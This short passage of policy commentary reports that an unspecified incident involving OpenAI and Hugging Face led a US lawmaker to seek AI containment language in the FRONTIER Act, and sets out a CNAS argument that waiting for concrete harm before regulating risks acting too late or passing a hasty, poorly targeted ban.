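AI has had only a partial test, an alarming incident that caused no mass casualties. It involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to try to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Congress had still not passed the bill by early December.

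CNAS warns that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late, because a dangerous model might already be public. A disaster could also lead to a hurried ban that covers the wrong systems and loses support once people feel its drawbacks. Frightened legislators would probably start with pending bills, so drafts that seem unlikely to pass in 2026 may still matter.
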